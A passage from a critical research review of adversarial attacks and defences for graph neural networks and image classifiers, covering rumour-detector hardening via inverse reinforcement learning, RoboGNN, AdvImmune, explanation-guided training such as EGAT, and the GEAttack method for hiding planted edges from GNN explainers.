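Real attackers differ, so one set of weights may not fit them all. MoE-BiEntIRL therefore uses a mixture of $K$ linear functions, called experts, usually fewer than ten. A gate $\alpha_k(s)$ decides how much each expert counts in a given situation, and the values for all the experts add up to 1. The combined reward is

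$$r_\theta(s,a) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_k(s)\, \theta_k^\top f(s,a)$$

Suppose there are two features, user influence and rumour suspicion. One expert gives them weights of 2 and 0, and the other gives them weights of 0 and 3. The gate sets the experts' shares at 0.75 and 0.25. An action with influence 0.8 and suspicion 0.4 then has a reward of 0.75 × 1.6 + 0.25 × 1.2 = 1.5. In this situation the mixture acts like a single linear function with weights of 1.5 and 0.75, and a platform would read these combined weights as the explanation.

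The captured moves aren't labelled by attacker type, so the method alternates between two steps. It first estimates how likely each expert is to have produced each move. If the gate assigns probabilities of 0.75 to the first expert and 0.25 to the second, and those experts give a move probabilities of 0.1 and 0.6, the second expert's share of the credit is 0.25 × 0.6 / (0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.6), or two thirds. The method then adjusts each expert's weights to fit the moves credited to it, and updates the gate to match.

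A learner trains on the inferred reward for 1,000 episodes. In every other episode of the first 500, the method has the learner repeat captured moves and gives them the highest reward seen so far. It also adjusts the reward function to match, which helps when the features describe the moves poorly.

This method interprets the attackers' behaviour, not the detector's internals. The weights show which links the captured attackers seemed to prefer, but attackers may prefer a link because it is easy to create rather than because the detector is weak there. The platform also can't learn from attacks it never caught, which may be the ones that exploit the worst weaknesses.

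### How closely the learned policy matches the attacks

Lyu, Li and colleagues had no captured attacks from real rumour spreaders, so they simulated attacks with four methods. Two of these, PageRank and GC-RWCS, needed little computation. PageRank links influential users and messages, while GC-RWCS selects important nodes without access to the model. The other two were PR-BCD, the gradient attack used in adversarial training, and AdRumor-RL. The learner received only the one to three most damaging attack sequences from each method.

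The target was a two-layer GCN. The Weibo graph had 10,280 nodes and 3,387 messages. The Pheme graph covered only the 2014 unrest in Ferguson and had 2,708 nodes and 1,143 messages. The table shows the total fall in the GCN's rumour probabilities for the target rumours. A fall of 1 is equivalent to one rumour's probability dropping from 1 to 0. EntIRL is an earlier method that infers a single linear reward.

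| Graph and added edges | Attack copied | Original attack | EntIRL | MoE-BiEntIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weibo, 5 | PR-BCD | 4.87 | 4.65 | 4.99 |
| Weibo, 5 | AdRumor-RL | 4.88 | 4.77 | 4.99 |
| Weibo, 5 | PageRank | 3.00 | 5.00 | 4.86 |
| Weibo, 20 | PR-BCD | 19.52 | 19.03 | 19.88 |
| Weibo, 20 | AdRumor-RL | 19.85 | 19.75 | 19.94 |
| Weibo, 20 | PageRank | 5.45 | 19.83 | 19.97 |
| Pheme, 5 | PR-BCD | 4.80 | 0.00 | 2.21 |
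| Pheme, 5 | AdRumor-RL | 5.95 | 0.02 | 4.97 |
| Pheme, 5 | PageRank | 2.99 | 0.00 | 1.49 |

On Weibo, the learned policies did at least as much damage as the originals, but so did EntIRL in several cases, which means the mixture added little. On Pheme, EntIRL learned almost nothing, while MoE-BiEntIRL did 46% to 83% of the original damage. The mixture may not be the reason for this difference, because MoE-BiEntIRL also had the repeated captured moves to learn from.

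A policy can do as much damage as the attacker it learned from and still behave differently. With 20 edges on Weibo, the policy learned from PageRank attacks did almost four times as much damage as those attacks, so it was more effective but imitated them poorly.

Comparing features tests the resemblance more directly. For the part of the graph under attack, four of the eight most important features in the inferred reward were also in AdRumor-RL's top eight, and for the part it was linked to, six were. With 33 features to choose from, two random lists of eight would share about two. The inferred reward therefore recovered some of what guided AdRumor-RL, although Lyu, Li and colleagues report this comparison for only one attack on one graph.

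### Retraining the rumour detector

The last step is to train the detector on both clean and attacked graphs, with the loss on attacked graphs weighted eight times as heavily. Data augmentation keeps the attack policy fixed, while adversarial training alternates between improving the policy and improving the detector, as in the min-max objective.

The table shows the results on Weibo with five added edges. The last three columns give the change in accuracy, in percentage points, under each attack.

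| Training | Source of the attacked graphs | Clean accuracy | PageRank | GC-RWCS | PR-BCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 70.40% | −0.40 | −0.44 | −0.20 |
| Captured samples only | PageRank | 70.60% | −0.18 | −0.24 | 0.00 |
| Captured samples only | GC-RWCS | 70.80% | −0.40 | −0.44 | −0.20 |
| Captured samples only | PR-BCD | 70.30% | −0.22 | −0.24 | 0.00 |
| Captured samples only | AdRumor-RL | 70.80% | −0.21 | −0.24 | 0.00 |
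| Captured samples only | all four | 70.80% | −0.28 | −0.34 | −0.10 |
| Data augmentation | PageRank | 70.70% | −0.50 | −0.54 | −0.30 |
| Data augmentation | GC-RWCS | 70.50% | −0.31 | −0.24 | 0.00 |
| Data augmentation | PR-BCD | 70.40% | −0.11 | −0.15 | +0.10 |
| Data augmentation | AdRumor-RL | 70.70% | −0.31 | −0.34 | −0.10 |
| Data augmentation | MoE-BiEntIRL | 70.70% | −0.11 | −0.15 | +0.10 |
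| Adversarial training | PageRank | 71.09% | −0.21 | −0.24 | 0.00 |
| Adversarial training | GC-RWCS | 70.21% | −0.40 | −0.44 | −0.20 |
| Adversarial training | PR-BCD | 70.40% | −0.31 | −0.34 | −0.10 |
| Adversarial training | AdRumor-RL | 70.70% | −0.31 | −0.34 | −0.10 |
| Adversarial training | MoE-BiEntIRL | 72.07% | −0.27 | −0.26 | 0.00 |

Lyu, Li and colleagues conclude that the generated samples improve robustness, but the differences are tiny. The test set has about 1,016 messages, so each message accounts for about 0.1 points. Even without a defence, the attacks reduced the number of correct answers by only two to four, which left almost no room for improvement. They report no error bars because repeating the experiments would have taken too much computation.

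With data augmentation, samples from plain PR-BCD changed accuracy by the same amounts as samples from MoE-BiEntIRL. PR-BCD needs full access to the detector, but a platform has that access to its own model, so it could have got the same benefit without capturing any attacks or inferring anyone's aims. In adversarial training, MoE-BiEntIRL had the highest accuracy both before and after the attacks, mainly because its clean accuracy was 1.7 points above that of the undefended detector. That gain is larger than the effect of any attack in the table, and it could be due to chance in a single training run.

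The experiment also did not test the retrained detectors against two harder attacks, AdRumor-RL and any attack with 20 edges.

To test whether the inferred reward helps, an experimenter could train three detectors on equal numbers of attacks: one on attacks from MoE-BiEntIRL, one on attacks from EntIRL, and one on attacks from a neural network that imitates the captured attacks without readable features. If the three detectors were equally robust, neither the mixture nor the readable features would have caused the gain. A fourth detector, trained on the same number of random links, would show how much of the gain comes from variety alone.

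### Larger gains and a test with random masks

Another study that retrained models on an attacked graph reports a much larger effect. In *Robustness Evaluation of Graph-based News Detection Using Network Structural Information*, Zeng, Peng and Li (2025) built an attack that divides the network into communities and coordinates fake accounts with low, medium and high influence. They then retrained five fake-news detectors on the altered network. Under attack, the detectors' scores for fake posts fell 41.5% less than before, averaged over the detectors and attacks. The attack could still lower a retrained GAT's average score from 93% to 56%. Zeng and colleagues didn't retrain the detectors on other attacks, so it isn't clear whether the analysis of communities contributed to the improvement.

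*SINCon* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) includes the kind of control that these studies lack. Its attacker uses a language model to write misleading replies and attaches them to the best-connected messages in a conversation. To defend against this, SINCon aims to make all messages matter about equally to the detector. It scores each message's influence from the number of links the message and its neighbours have. It then makes one copy of the conversation without the most influential 10% of messages and another without the least influential 10%, and trains the detector to represent both copies like the original.

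For the control, they removed random messages instead. The table gives the results on Weibo for two detectors.

| Detector | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiGCN | Ordinary | 91.4% | 64.6% |
| BiGCN | Random removal | 84.3% | 80.2% |
| BiGCN | Removal by influence | 90.9% | 87.0% |
| GACL | Ordinary | 90.0% | 73.3% |
| GACL | Random removal | 80.6% | 81.2% |
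| GACL | Removal by influence | 90.0% | 89.3% |

Random removal narrowed the gap between clean and attacked accuracy about as much as removal guided by influence scores. The attack lowered BiGCN's accuracy by about 4 points with either kind of removal, compared with 27 points after ordinary training. It lowered GACL's accuracy by less than a point with influence scores and not at all with random removal. Zhang, Liu and colleagues take their results as evidence that balancing influence makes the detector robust, but the similar results with random removal weaken that interpretation. Influence scores were still useful because they preserved clean accuracy.

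SINCon computes its scores by counting links rather than by explaining the detector's predictions. *RumorGuard* (2026) trains a network to score each node's importance, and uses the scores to separate informative parts of a rumour's graph from noise. Random scores would be a useful control for that design too.

### RoboGNN and its definition of robustness

*RoboGNN* (Guan, Ma and Wu, 2022) looks for weaknesses in a graph's links. It identifies a small set of links that the defender should protect from changes, then retrains the model until it meets a robustness target.

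The defender chooses the target nodes $V_T$ and a vulnerable set $E_p$, which contains the links that an attacker might add or delete. The attacker can change at most $p$ of them. For a target node $v$ with the correct label $y$, the worst-case margin is

$$m^*(v) = \min_{c \neq y}\; \min_{\tilde{G}}\; \pi_{\tilde{G}}(v)^\top \big(Z_{:,y} - Z_{:,c}\big)$$

Here $\tilde{G}$ ranges over all the graphs the attacker can make. $Z_{:,c}$ holds every node's score for class $c$, and $\pi_{\tilde{G}}(v)$, computed with a version of PageRank, measures how much each node counts towards the prediction for $v$. If the margin is positive, the correct class still scores highest after the worst attack. The graph and model together are $(p, \theta)$-robust if the margin is positive for at least a fraction $\theta$ of the target nodes.

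Checking a model's robustness exactly is NP-hard, so RoboGNN uses an approximate search for the worst changes. It also relies on the fact that a model able to withstand attacks on a set of links can withstand attacks on any subset of them, so protecting another link never makes a robust model less robust.

As an example of protection, suppose an attacker can make one change to the toy classifier's graph, and the vulnerable set contains the edges to a, b and c and the missing edge to d. The worst change is to add the edge to d, which lowers the mean to −0.12. If the defender blocks that, the worst change is to delete the edge to a, which lowers the mean to −0.033. If the defender also protects that edge, the worst remaining change leaves the mean at 0.133, so the prediction is safe. The protection set is the edge to a and the missing edge to d.

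### The RoboGNN algorithm

RoboGNN builds the protection set and retrains the model in a loop:

1. Compute the worst-case margin for every target node, and stop if a fraction $\theta$ of them are positive.
2. Among the nodes with negative margins, pick the one closest to zero, because it should need the fewest protected links.
3. Try protecting each vulnerable link near that node, and keep the one that improves its worst case most. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the other nodes that are not yet robust.
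4. Update the graph, restoring any protected link that differs from its recorded state.
5. Retrain the model with a loss that penalises small worst-case margins, then return to step 1.

The loss in step 5 is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{v \in V_T}\Big[\ell_{CE}(v) + \sum_{c \neq y_v} \max\big(0,\; m - m^*_{y_v,c}(v)\big)\Big]$$

where $\ell_{CE}$ is the usual classification loss, $m^*_{y_v,c}(v)$ is the worst-case lead of the correct class over class $c$, and $m$ is the lead the defender wants. The second term is zero once every lead is at least that large.

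This is closer to the full loop than the rumour studies are, because the list of weak links directly affects both the graph and the retraining. However, the list comes from a search for damaging changes rather than from an explanation of what the model relies on.

The guarantee also covers only changes within a vulnerable set of links. On Cora, this set contained 1,650 links and left out millions of other pairs of nodes. The goal was for 95% of the target nodes to withstand any 177 changes within the set. The formula for the margin describes models that use PageRank, so it is unclear how far the guarantee applies to a GCN.

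### What RoboGNN improved

Guan, Ma and Wu tested RoboGNN on graphs in which a mixture of attacks had changed up to 30% of the edges. On Cora, it raised a GCN's accuracy from 44.1% to 76.7% and that of π-PPNP, a PageRank-based model, from 43.0% to 75.9%. π-PPNP gained less on Citeseer (50.0% to 56.9%) and PubMed (40.8% to 43.9%). They report that RoboGNN did better than two other defences, Pro-GNN and a robustly trained π-PPNP, when attackers changed 10% to 20% of the edges.

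A separate experiment makes the GCN results look less impressive. To test whether the protection set could help repair a graph, the researchers trained new GCNs on an attacked graph and on RoboGNN's repaired version of it. The table lists these accuracies beside the main results.

| Graph | Original GCN | New GCN, attacked graph | New GCN, repaired graph | RoboGNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 44.1% | 71.3% | 73.1% | 76.7% |
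| Citeseer | 39.7% | 51.0% | 56.1% | 54.0% |
| PubMed | 49.7% | 64.1% | 65.0% | 65.4% |

The two experiments may have used different attacked graphs. But if the graphs were similar, training a new GCN on the attacked graph would account for most of the improvement. RoboGNN would add only 1 to 5 points, and on Citeseer, an ordinary GCN trained on the repaired graph would do better than RoboGNN.

The number of links RoboGNN needs to protect is also uncertain. On Cora, accuracy rose from 51% to 57% as the limit on protected links rose from 20 to 100. Even the higher figure is well below the 76.7% in the main results, which suggests that the full method protected many more than 100 links.

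RoboGNN changes the graph, the model and the attacker's options at once. To separate the effects of these changes, an experimenter could repair the graph without the robust loss, use the robust loss without protecting any links, and run the full method with randomly chosen links. Guan, Ma and Wu didn't try random links, but an earlier study did.

### Protecting links at random

*Adversarial Immunization for Certifiable Robustness on Graphs* (Tao, Shen and colleagues, 2020) also selects links to protect, but doesn't retrain the model. Its method, AdvImmune, computes the worst attack on the graph and uses gradients to estimate how much protecting each link would help. It protects the link with the highest estimate, updates the estimates, and repeats until it has protected as many links as allowed.

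They compared this with protecting links chosen at random, either from all links or only from those the worst attack would change. They also tested two kinds of robust training, which changes the model instead of protecting links. The table shows the share of nodes whose predictions provably withstand any allowed attack when the attacker can both add and delete links.

| Defence | Citeseer | Cora-ML | Reddit |
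|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.1% | 13.1% | 27.3% |
| Random links | 48.1% | 13.1% | 27.3% |
| Random links from the worst attack | 55.7% | 18.7% | 34.9% |
| AdvImmune | 63.4% | 26.4% | 39.8% |
| Better kind of robust training | 54.4% | 16.0% | 38.3% |

Protecting random links achieved nothing, so the choice of links matters. About half of AdvImmune's gain came from knowing which links the worst attack would change, and the rest came from choosing well among them. This is good evidence that finding specific weaknesses can help a defence, though AdvImmune finds them by simulating attacks.

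On Cora-ML, the protected links tended to lie on many of the shortest paths between other nodes. Only about 60% of them joined papers on the same subject, compared with 80% of all edges. A defender who protected links between similar papers would have missed many of them, and Tao and colleagues' similarity-based defences did poorly.

The amount of protection needed varied widely. In the experiment above, the limit was 1% of all node pairs, which on Cora-ML is at least 39,000 pairs, about five times the number of edges. Most of these pairs are unconnected, so the defender has to prevent anyone from linking them. When the attacker could only delete edges, protecting 5% of the edges raised the number of robust nodes by 12% on Citeseer, 42% on Cora-ML and 65% on Reddit. *Graph Adversarial Immunization for Certifiable Robustness* (2023) extends the method to protecting whole nodes, so that an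 attacker can't add or delete any of their edges.

AdvImmune also did better than robust training against Metattack, which could change 20% of the edges. On Cora-ML, accuracy under attack was 81.5% with AdvImmune protecting 5% of the edges, 77.5% with no defence, and 73.4% with the better kind of robust training. But this comparison favours AdvImmune, because the attacker couldn't change the protected edges, while the robustly trained models were tested with no edges protected. A fairer test would protect the same edges for both the ordinary model and the robustly trained one, to show whether retraining adds anything once the weakest edges are protected.

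## Explanation constraints in the training loss

A defender can also use explanations in the training loss, without protecting any links. An extra term penalises the model when it relies on parts of the input that an explainer has marked as spurious, or when its explanations change under attack. The only direct comparisons with adversarial training use images, and they provide little evidence that the extra term makes predictions more robust.

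### The three terms and their weights

The general loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}} + \lambda_{\text{adv}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + \lambda_{\text{exp}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{exp}}$$

The first term is the usual classification loss on clean inputs, and the second is the loss on attacked inputs. The third term depends on the explanation $\Phi(x)$, the scores an explainer gives to the parts of an input $x$. This term can measure how far the scores are from a mask of the parts that should matter, how sensitive the model is to parts marked as spurious, or how much the scores change when an attack turns $x$ into $x'$.

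The weights set how much each term counts. If the three losses are 0.4, 1.2 and 0.6, with $\lambda_{\text{adv}} = 0.5$ and $\lambda_{\text{exp}} = 1$, the total is 0.4 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.6. Setting $\lambda_{\text{exp}}$ to zero leaves a form of adversarial training, and setting $\lambda_{\text{adv}}$ to zero leaves training on clean inputs with guided explanations. The terms have different scales, so equal weights don't mean equal influence. If $\lambda_{\text{exp}}$ is too large, the model may match the mask while ignoring useful evidence.

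Part of the motivation comes from *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019), which found that image networks trained to resist attacks have more interpretable saliency maps. But this doesn't show that making a network's saliency maps more interpretable would make it robust.

### What EGAT's 37% gain means

*Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines all three terms in a method called EGAT. During training, EGAT attacks each image with projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes the pixels in small steps that raise the loss. The adversarial term penalises changes in the prediction and, with a weight of 0.2, changes in the model's heatmap. The heatmap comes from Grad-CAM, an explainer that shows which regions of an image contribute to the prediction. The explanation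 term pulls the heatmap towards a mask, and a fourth term trains the model on blends of two images from the same class. The adversarial, explanation and blending terms have weights of 0.5, 1 and 1.

The mask is a greyscale copy of the image, so it needs no human annotation. But it marks bright pixels as important, which means a white wall would count for more than a black dog in front of it.

Chen and colleagues report a 37% gain in adversarial accuracy without naming the baseline. The figure matches their results on VLCS, a group of four photo datasets, where EGAT's average accuracy under attack was 62.8%, compared with 25.9% for the two best rivals, DRE and IGR. The gain is therefore about 37 percentage points, and EGAT's accuracy was more than twice as high. On Terra Incognita, four sets of wildlife photos, EGAT led DRE by 28 points. These figures are for a ten-step PGD attack that could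 change each pixel by up to 0.02.

EGAT was compared with methods including DRE, which keeps explanations consistent across different kinds of data, and IGR, which penalises large gradients, but not with plain adversarial training using PGD. The closest substitute for that baseline is a version of EGAT without the mask term. The table gives accuracy under attack on four of the eight datasets.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | EGAT without the adversarial term | EGAT without the mask term | Full EGAT |
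|---|---|---|---|---|
| LabelMe | 4.2% | 11.3% | 55.7% | 55.7% |
| VOC2007 | 13.0% | 17.2% | 47.6% | 45.2% |
| Location 38 | 9.8% | 36.2% | 54.3% | 54.5% |
| Location 100 | 12.1% | 26.6% | 62.4% | 55.3% |

Accuracy averaged 58.1% across the eight datasets without the mask term and 56.5% with it. The mask term slightly reduced EGAT's robustness, most of which comes from the adversarial term. The version without the mask term still penalised unstable heatmaps, so the experiment doesn't show whether that penalty helped.

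Chen and colleagues accept that a defender who doesn't need explanations could leave out the mask term. They recommend the term where people have to check the model's reasoning, though it didn't improve explanations consistently. Removing the highlighted region lowered the predicted probability more with the mask term than without it, but only on four of the eight datasets.

They also tried three other attacks and larger changes to the pixels. EGAT was nearly always the most accurate method, although its accuracy was only about 10% to 20% under strong PGD attacks on Terra Incognita. The gradient attacks used the defended model's own gradients, but none of the attacks was designed to exploit the explanation terms.

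### Refinement guided by LIME and Grad-CAM

*Explainability-Guided Defense* (Wang, Nayyem and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the loop of training, explaining and hardening. It uses LIME, an explainer that makes many altered copies of an input, records the model's prediction for each copy and fits a simple linear model to the results. The linear model's coefficients are the importance scores.

After ordinary training, the method marks a feature as spurious if it meets any of these conditions:

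- LIME gives it a high score, but a separate, well-trained network doesn't treat it as important.
- The prediction is very sensitive to small changes in it.
- Its LIME score varies a lot when the input changes slightly.

The method then masks the spurious features and retrains the model with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + \frac{\lambda}{|\mathcal{F}|}\sum_{j \in \mathcal{F}} \left\|\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_j}\right\|^2$$

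where $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of spurious features. The last term makes the prediction less sensitive to them. The adversarial term uses the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which attacks an image in a single step. The method then runs LIME again and repeats the process.

The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on two sets of small photos. The number after each attack's name is the largest change allowed to a pixel.

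| Dataset and model | FGSM, 0.01 | FGSM, 0.03 | PGD, 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, before refinement | 54.3% | 22.0% | 44.1% |
| CIFAR-10, after refinement | 72.6% | 50.1% | 71.4% |
| CIFAR-100, before refinement | 30.4% | 11.4% | 23.1% |
| CIFAR-100, after refinement | 43.6% | 24.6% | 42.0% |

The gains are large, but Wang and colleagues compared the refined model only with the unrefined one. The refinement includes adversarial training, which they didn't test alone, so LIME may have contributed little. They also didn't try an attack adapted to the defence, such as one that concentrates on features LIME hadn't marked.

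On CIFAR-10-C, which adds noise, blur and other corruptions to the CIFAR-10 images, the refined model's average accuracy under the weaker FGSM attack was 87.2%. This is also hard to reconcile with the table, because corrupted images should be harder to classify. The two tests probably used different models or settings.

In the earlier *Explainability-Driven Defense*, Wang, Uddin and colleagues (2025) used Grad-CAM to decide what to mask. They tried keeping only the highlighted regions, blurring the edges of the mask to preserve some context, and removing features that only the baseline model relied on. All three improved accuracy under FGSM, and the blurred mask helped most under PGD, which suggests that a strict mask removes some useful context.

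### A direct comparison with weak adversarial training

In *Exploring the Interplay of Interpretability and Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, Guesmi, Aswani and Shafique (2024) tested saliency-guided training, which replaces the pixels that have the smallest gradients with random values and penalises the model if its prediction changes. They used adversarial training as a baseline and also combined the two methods by attacking each image before masking it.

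On MNIST handwritten digits, Guesmi and colleagues ran a PGD attack that could change each pixel by up to 0.2. Accuracy under attack was 16.4% with ordinary training, 49.1% with saliency-guided training, 8.3% with adversarial training and 55.7% with saliency-guided and adversarial training combined. Adversarial training did worse than ordinary training, evidently because it used only single-step FGSM attacks, which didn't prepare the model for PGD. The researchers would have needed to train the adversarial baseline on multi-step attacks to show that saliency guidance beats strong adversarial training.

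A loss that stabilises explanations may work better than one based on masks. According to *Saliency Guided Adversarial Training for Learning Generalizable Features* (2022), a 2019 study trained image models to keep their Integrated Gradients scores stable, and their predictions were about as robust as those of models trained with existing robust methods, sometimes more so. The stability of their explanations improved more consistently than the robustness of their predictions.

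### Graph models trained on explanations

The closest graph equivalent of a mask loss is explanation supervision. Etemadyrad, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Global explanation supervision for Graph Neural Networks*, add this term to a GNN's prediction loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{exp}} = \alpha_n\,\text{dist}(M, M') + \alpha_e\,\text{dist}(E, E')$$

$M$ and $E$ are the model's importance scores for nodes and edges, and $M'$ and $E'$ are the corresponding scores from human annotators. The weights $\alpha_n$ and $\alpha_e$ balance the node and edge terms. Other regularisers encourage sparse explanations and agreement between the node and edge scores.

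The explainer must be differentiable with respect to the GNN's weights so that training can adjust them to reduce errors in the explanation. Etemadyrad and colleagues therefore use explanations computed directly from the network, such as gradients. GNNExplainer runs a separate optimisation for each prediction, which prevents end-to-end training. The LIME method avoids the problem by running the explainer between rounds of training and putting only gradients in the loss. A graph version could use GNNExplainer in the same way.

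Explanation supervision aims to improve predictions and explanations on ordinary graphs, not to resist attacks. *MEGAN* (2022), a graph attention network with the same aim, learned to reproduce the correct explanations almost perfectly on a synthetic dataset. *Towards Training GNNs using Explanation Directed Message Passing* (2022) instead uses an explainer's scores in message passing during training and reports better classification and more faithful explanations.

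### Graph models that select their own evidence

Some GNNs learn which neighbours to use as part of making a prediction, so the selected neighbours can also serve as an explanation. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Graph Information Bottleneck*, train such a model to minimise

$$-I(Y; Z) + \beta\, I(\mathcal{D}; Z)$$

where $Z$ is the node representations, $Y$ the labels, $\mathcal{D}$ the graph and its features, and $I$ mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The first term rewards information about the labels, and the second penalises all information taken from the graph. In each layer, the model samples neighbours using learned attention weights and passes messages only from those.

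They tested two versions, which sample neighbours differently, against Nettack. The table gives accuracy on 40 target nodes for both versions, an ordinary GAT, and a GCN with the Jaccard filter.

| Graph, attack and number of changes | GAT | Jaccard filter | GIB-Cat | GIB-Bern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, evasion, 1 | 48.0% | 48.5% | 63.0% | 64.0% |
| Cora, evasion, 4 | 32.5% | 30.0% | 36.5% | 37.5% |
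| PubMed, evasion, 1 | 41.0% | 37.5% | 72.0% | 76.0% |
| PubMed, evasion, 4 | 31.0% | 30.0% | 31.5% | 31.5% |
| Citeseer, evasion, 1 | 49.0% | 41.0% | 51.0% | 49.0% |
| Citeseer, poisoning, 1 | 38.0% | 42.5% | 30.0% | 35.0% |

The advantage on PubMed was more than 30 points with one change but disappeared by four changes. On Citeseer, both versions did worse than an ordinary GAT under poisoning. Wu and colleagues explain that many Citeseer nodes have very few edges, so the best attack adds an edge between the target and a very different node, which is the kind of edge the Jaccard filter removes.

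*A Unified Framework of Graph Information Bottleneck for Robustness and Membership Privacy* (2023) adds a separate network to guide the selection of neighbours. This network estimates how much the features of two linked nodes reveal about each other, and the paper's model, RM-GIB, learns to drop neighbours with low estimates. When Metattack changed the graph at a rate of 20%, RM-GIB's accuracy was 71.1% on Cora and 77.3% on PubMed. An ordinary GCN scored 61.9% and 67.5%, and the 2020 model scored 65.6% and 61.5%.

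Removing the guidance lowered RM-GIB's accuracy, which suggests that the bottleneck loss alone doesn't filter planted edges well. The guidance resembles a similarity filter. RM-GIB also trains on pseudo-labels, and Gosch and colleagues found that this can raise robust accuracy without adversarial training.

*Towards Self-Explainable Graph Neural Network* (2021) explains a prediction by pointing to the most similar labelled nodes. To make the similarities less sensitive to noise, it trains on graphs with 10% of their edges replaced. *Exploring Concept Subspace for Self-explainable Text-Attributed Graph Learning* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) bases predictions on short phrases that describe a node and its surroundings. It reports better accuracy on altered graphs, but its "adversarial" test adds and drops edges at random, which is much easier to withstand than a planned attack.

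Neither the 2020 model nor RM-GIB was compared with adversarial training, so their results don't show whether selecting evidence is a better defence.

### Obstacles to using the image methods on graphs

Image attacks make small changes to pixels that already exist, while graph attacks add or delete whole edges. The theory behind EGAT depends on this difference. If two inputs differ only in their background, by an amount $\Delta$, Chen and colleagues bound the change in the prediction by

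$$\|f(x') - f(x)\| \le \|\nabla_{\text{bg}} f(x)\|\,\|\Delta\| + \frac{\kappa}{2}\|\Delta\|^2$$

where $\nabla_{\text{bg}} f$ is the model's sensitivity to the background and $\kappa$ limits how quickly the explanation can change. Suppose training has reduced the sensitivity to zero and $\kappa$ is 4. If $\Delta$ is 0.02, the prediction can change by at most 0.0008. An added edge changes an entry of the adjacency matrix from 0 to 1, so $\Delta$ is 1 and the bound is 2, too loose to guarantee anything about a probability. A GNN could have perfectly stable gradients on the clean graph and still be easy to mislead with one edge.

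A mask over a graph's existing edges also has no entry for an edge that an attacker might add, such as the one to d in the toy classifier. Penalising existing edges can still affect added ones, because a GNN applies the same weights to every edge. If the toy classifier has an adjustable weight $w$ on the node's own feature, training can reduce the influence of c only by raising $w$. This also reduces the influence of a, b and any edge the attacker adds, so the model becomes safer only by relying less on the graph. A real GNN can treat neighbours differently according to their features, so it is better able to avoid this trade-off.

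Explanations are harder for people to annotate in graphs than in images, because people can usually point to the dog in a photo but can seldom say which citations should determine a paper's subject. Chemistry is a partial exception because some of the relevant structures are known, such as mutagenic NO₂ groups. Etemadyrad and colleagues note that human annotation is expensive, and Han and colleagues argue that even a small explanatory subgraph can be hard for people to understand.

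Automatic masks are an imperfect substitute, even for images. In *From Attribution to Action* (2025), masks from a general-purpose segmentation model gave lower accuracy than no mask on all four VLCS datasets, while masks learned for the task did better on three. On a graph, feature similarity could provide the mask, as in RM-GIB, but this would penalise useful edges where neighbours often belong to different classes. If an attacker has poisoned the training graph, a mask learned from it could also label the planted edges as important.

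A defender could extend the penalty to missing edges by sampling pairs of unconnected nodes and penalising the model's sensitivity to an edge between them. But adversarial training with PR-BCD already samples node pairs and computes their gradients, so the penalty would need to improve on it while using much the same information.

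## How attacks and hardening change the explanations

Defenders can use an explainer's scores to delete edges, choose training examples or add a term to the loss. All of these uses rely on scores that the attacker hasn't influenced. But an attacker who knows about the explainer may try to change a prediction while keeping the edges they added out of the explanation. Or they may change the explanation but not the prediction, so that the defender deletes or protects the wrong edges.

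### Hiding planted edges from the explainer

An edge must influence a prediction to change it, and explainers look for influential edges. In the toy classifier, a single added neighbour flips the prediction only if its feature is below −0.9. Such a neighbour supports "negative" more strongly than c, whose feature is −0.8, so it always ranks first.

An attacker can get around this by adding two neighbours, each with a feature of −0.5. Together they lower the mean to −0.017, which flips the prediction, but each supports "negative" less than c does. A defender who deletes the top-ranked edge therefore removes the genuine edge to c. This raises the mean to 0.14 and corrects the prediction, so the repair seems to have worked even though both planted edges are still in the graph.

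Fan and colleagues, who had proposed GNNExplainer as a way to inspect suspicious predictions, designed an attack called GEAttack to evade it. For a target node $v$ and a wrong label $\hat{y}$ that the attacker wants, GEAttack minimises

$$\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(A', X)_v,\, \hat{y}\big) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{u \in \mathcal{N}(v)} M^{(T)}_{vu}\, B_{vu}$$

The first term falls as the model becomes more confident in the wrong label. In the second, $M^{(T)}$ is the mask that GNNExplainer would reach after $T$ steps on the altered graph, and $B_{vu}$ is 1 if the clean graph had no edge between $v$ and $u$, and 0 otherwise. This term penalises only the weight that the explainer gives to planted edges. GEAttack adds one edge at a time, simulating the explainer each time to choose the edge that best serves both aims. It needs full access to the model and the explainer, and the number of edges it could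 add was limited to the target node's degree.

GEAttack succeeded on at least 99% of targets. The table compares how visible its edges were with how visible Nettack's were.

| Graph and explainer | Planted edges in the top 15, Nettack | Planted edges in the top 15, GEAttack | NDCG, Nettack | NDCG, GEAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer, GNNExplainer | 66% | 64% | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Cora, GNNExplainer | 64% | 65% | 0.36 | 0.36 |
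| ACM, GNNExplainer | 44% | 38% | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Citeseer, PGExplainer | 41% | 29% | 0.23 | 0.16 |

The results only partly support Fan and colleagues' conclusion that GEAttack's edges are much harder to detect. On ACM, these edges appeared much lower in the ranking, and PGExplainer found them about as rarely as it found random edges. But on Cora and Citeseer, GNNExplainer found them about as often as it found Nettack's, with differences smaller than the variation between runs. GNNExplainer already hardly distinguished Nettack's edges from random ones, so GEAttack could do little to make its edges harder to find.

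The drop is larger compared with a plain gradient attack, which left 73% of its edges in the top 15 on Cora. A simpler way to hide edges, restricting the gradient attack to those missing from GNNExplainer's output, barely helped, leaving 72% in the top 15. On Cora, GEAttack succeeded on every target when $\lambda$, the weight on hiding, was 20, but on only 95% when $\lambda$ was 50, and larger values made the edges no harder to find. As with Nettack, a defender could still find every planted edge by listing the target's own edges.

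### Changing the explanation but not the prediction

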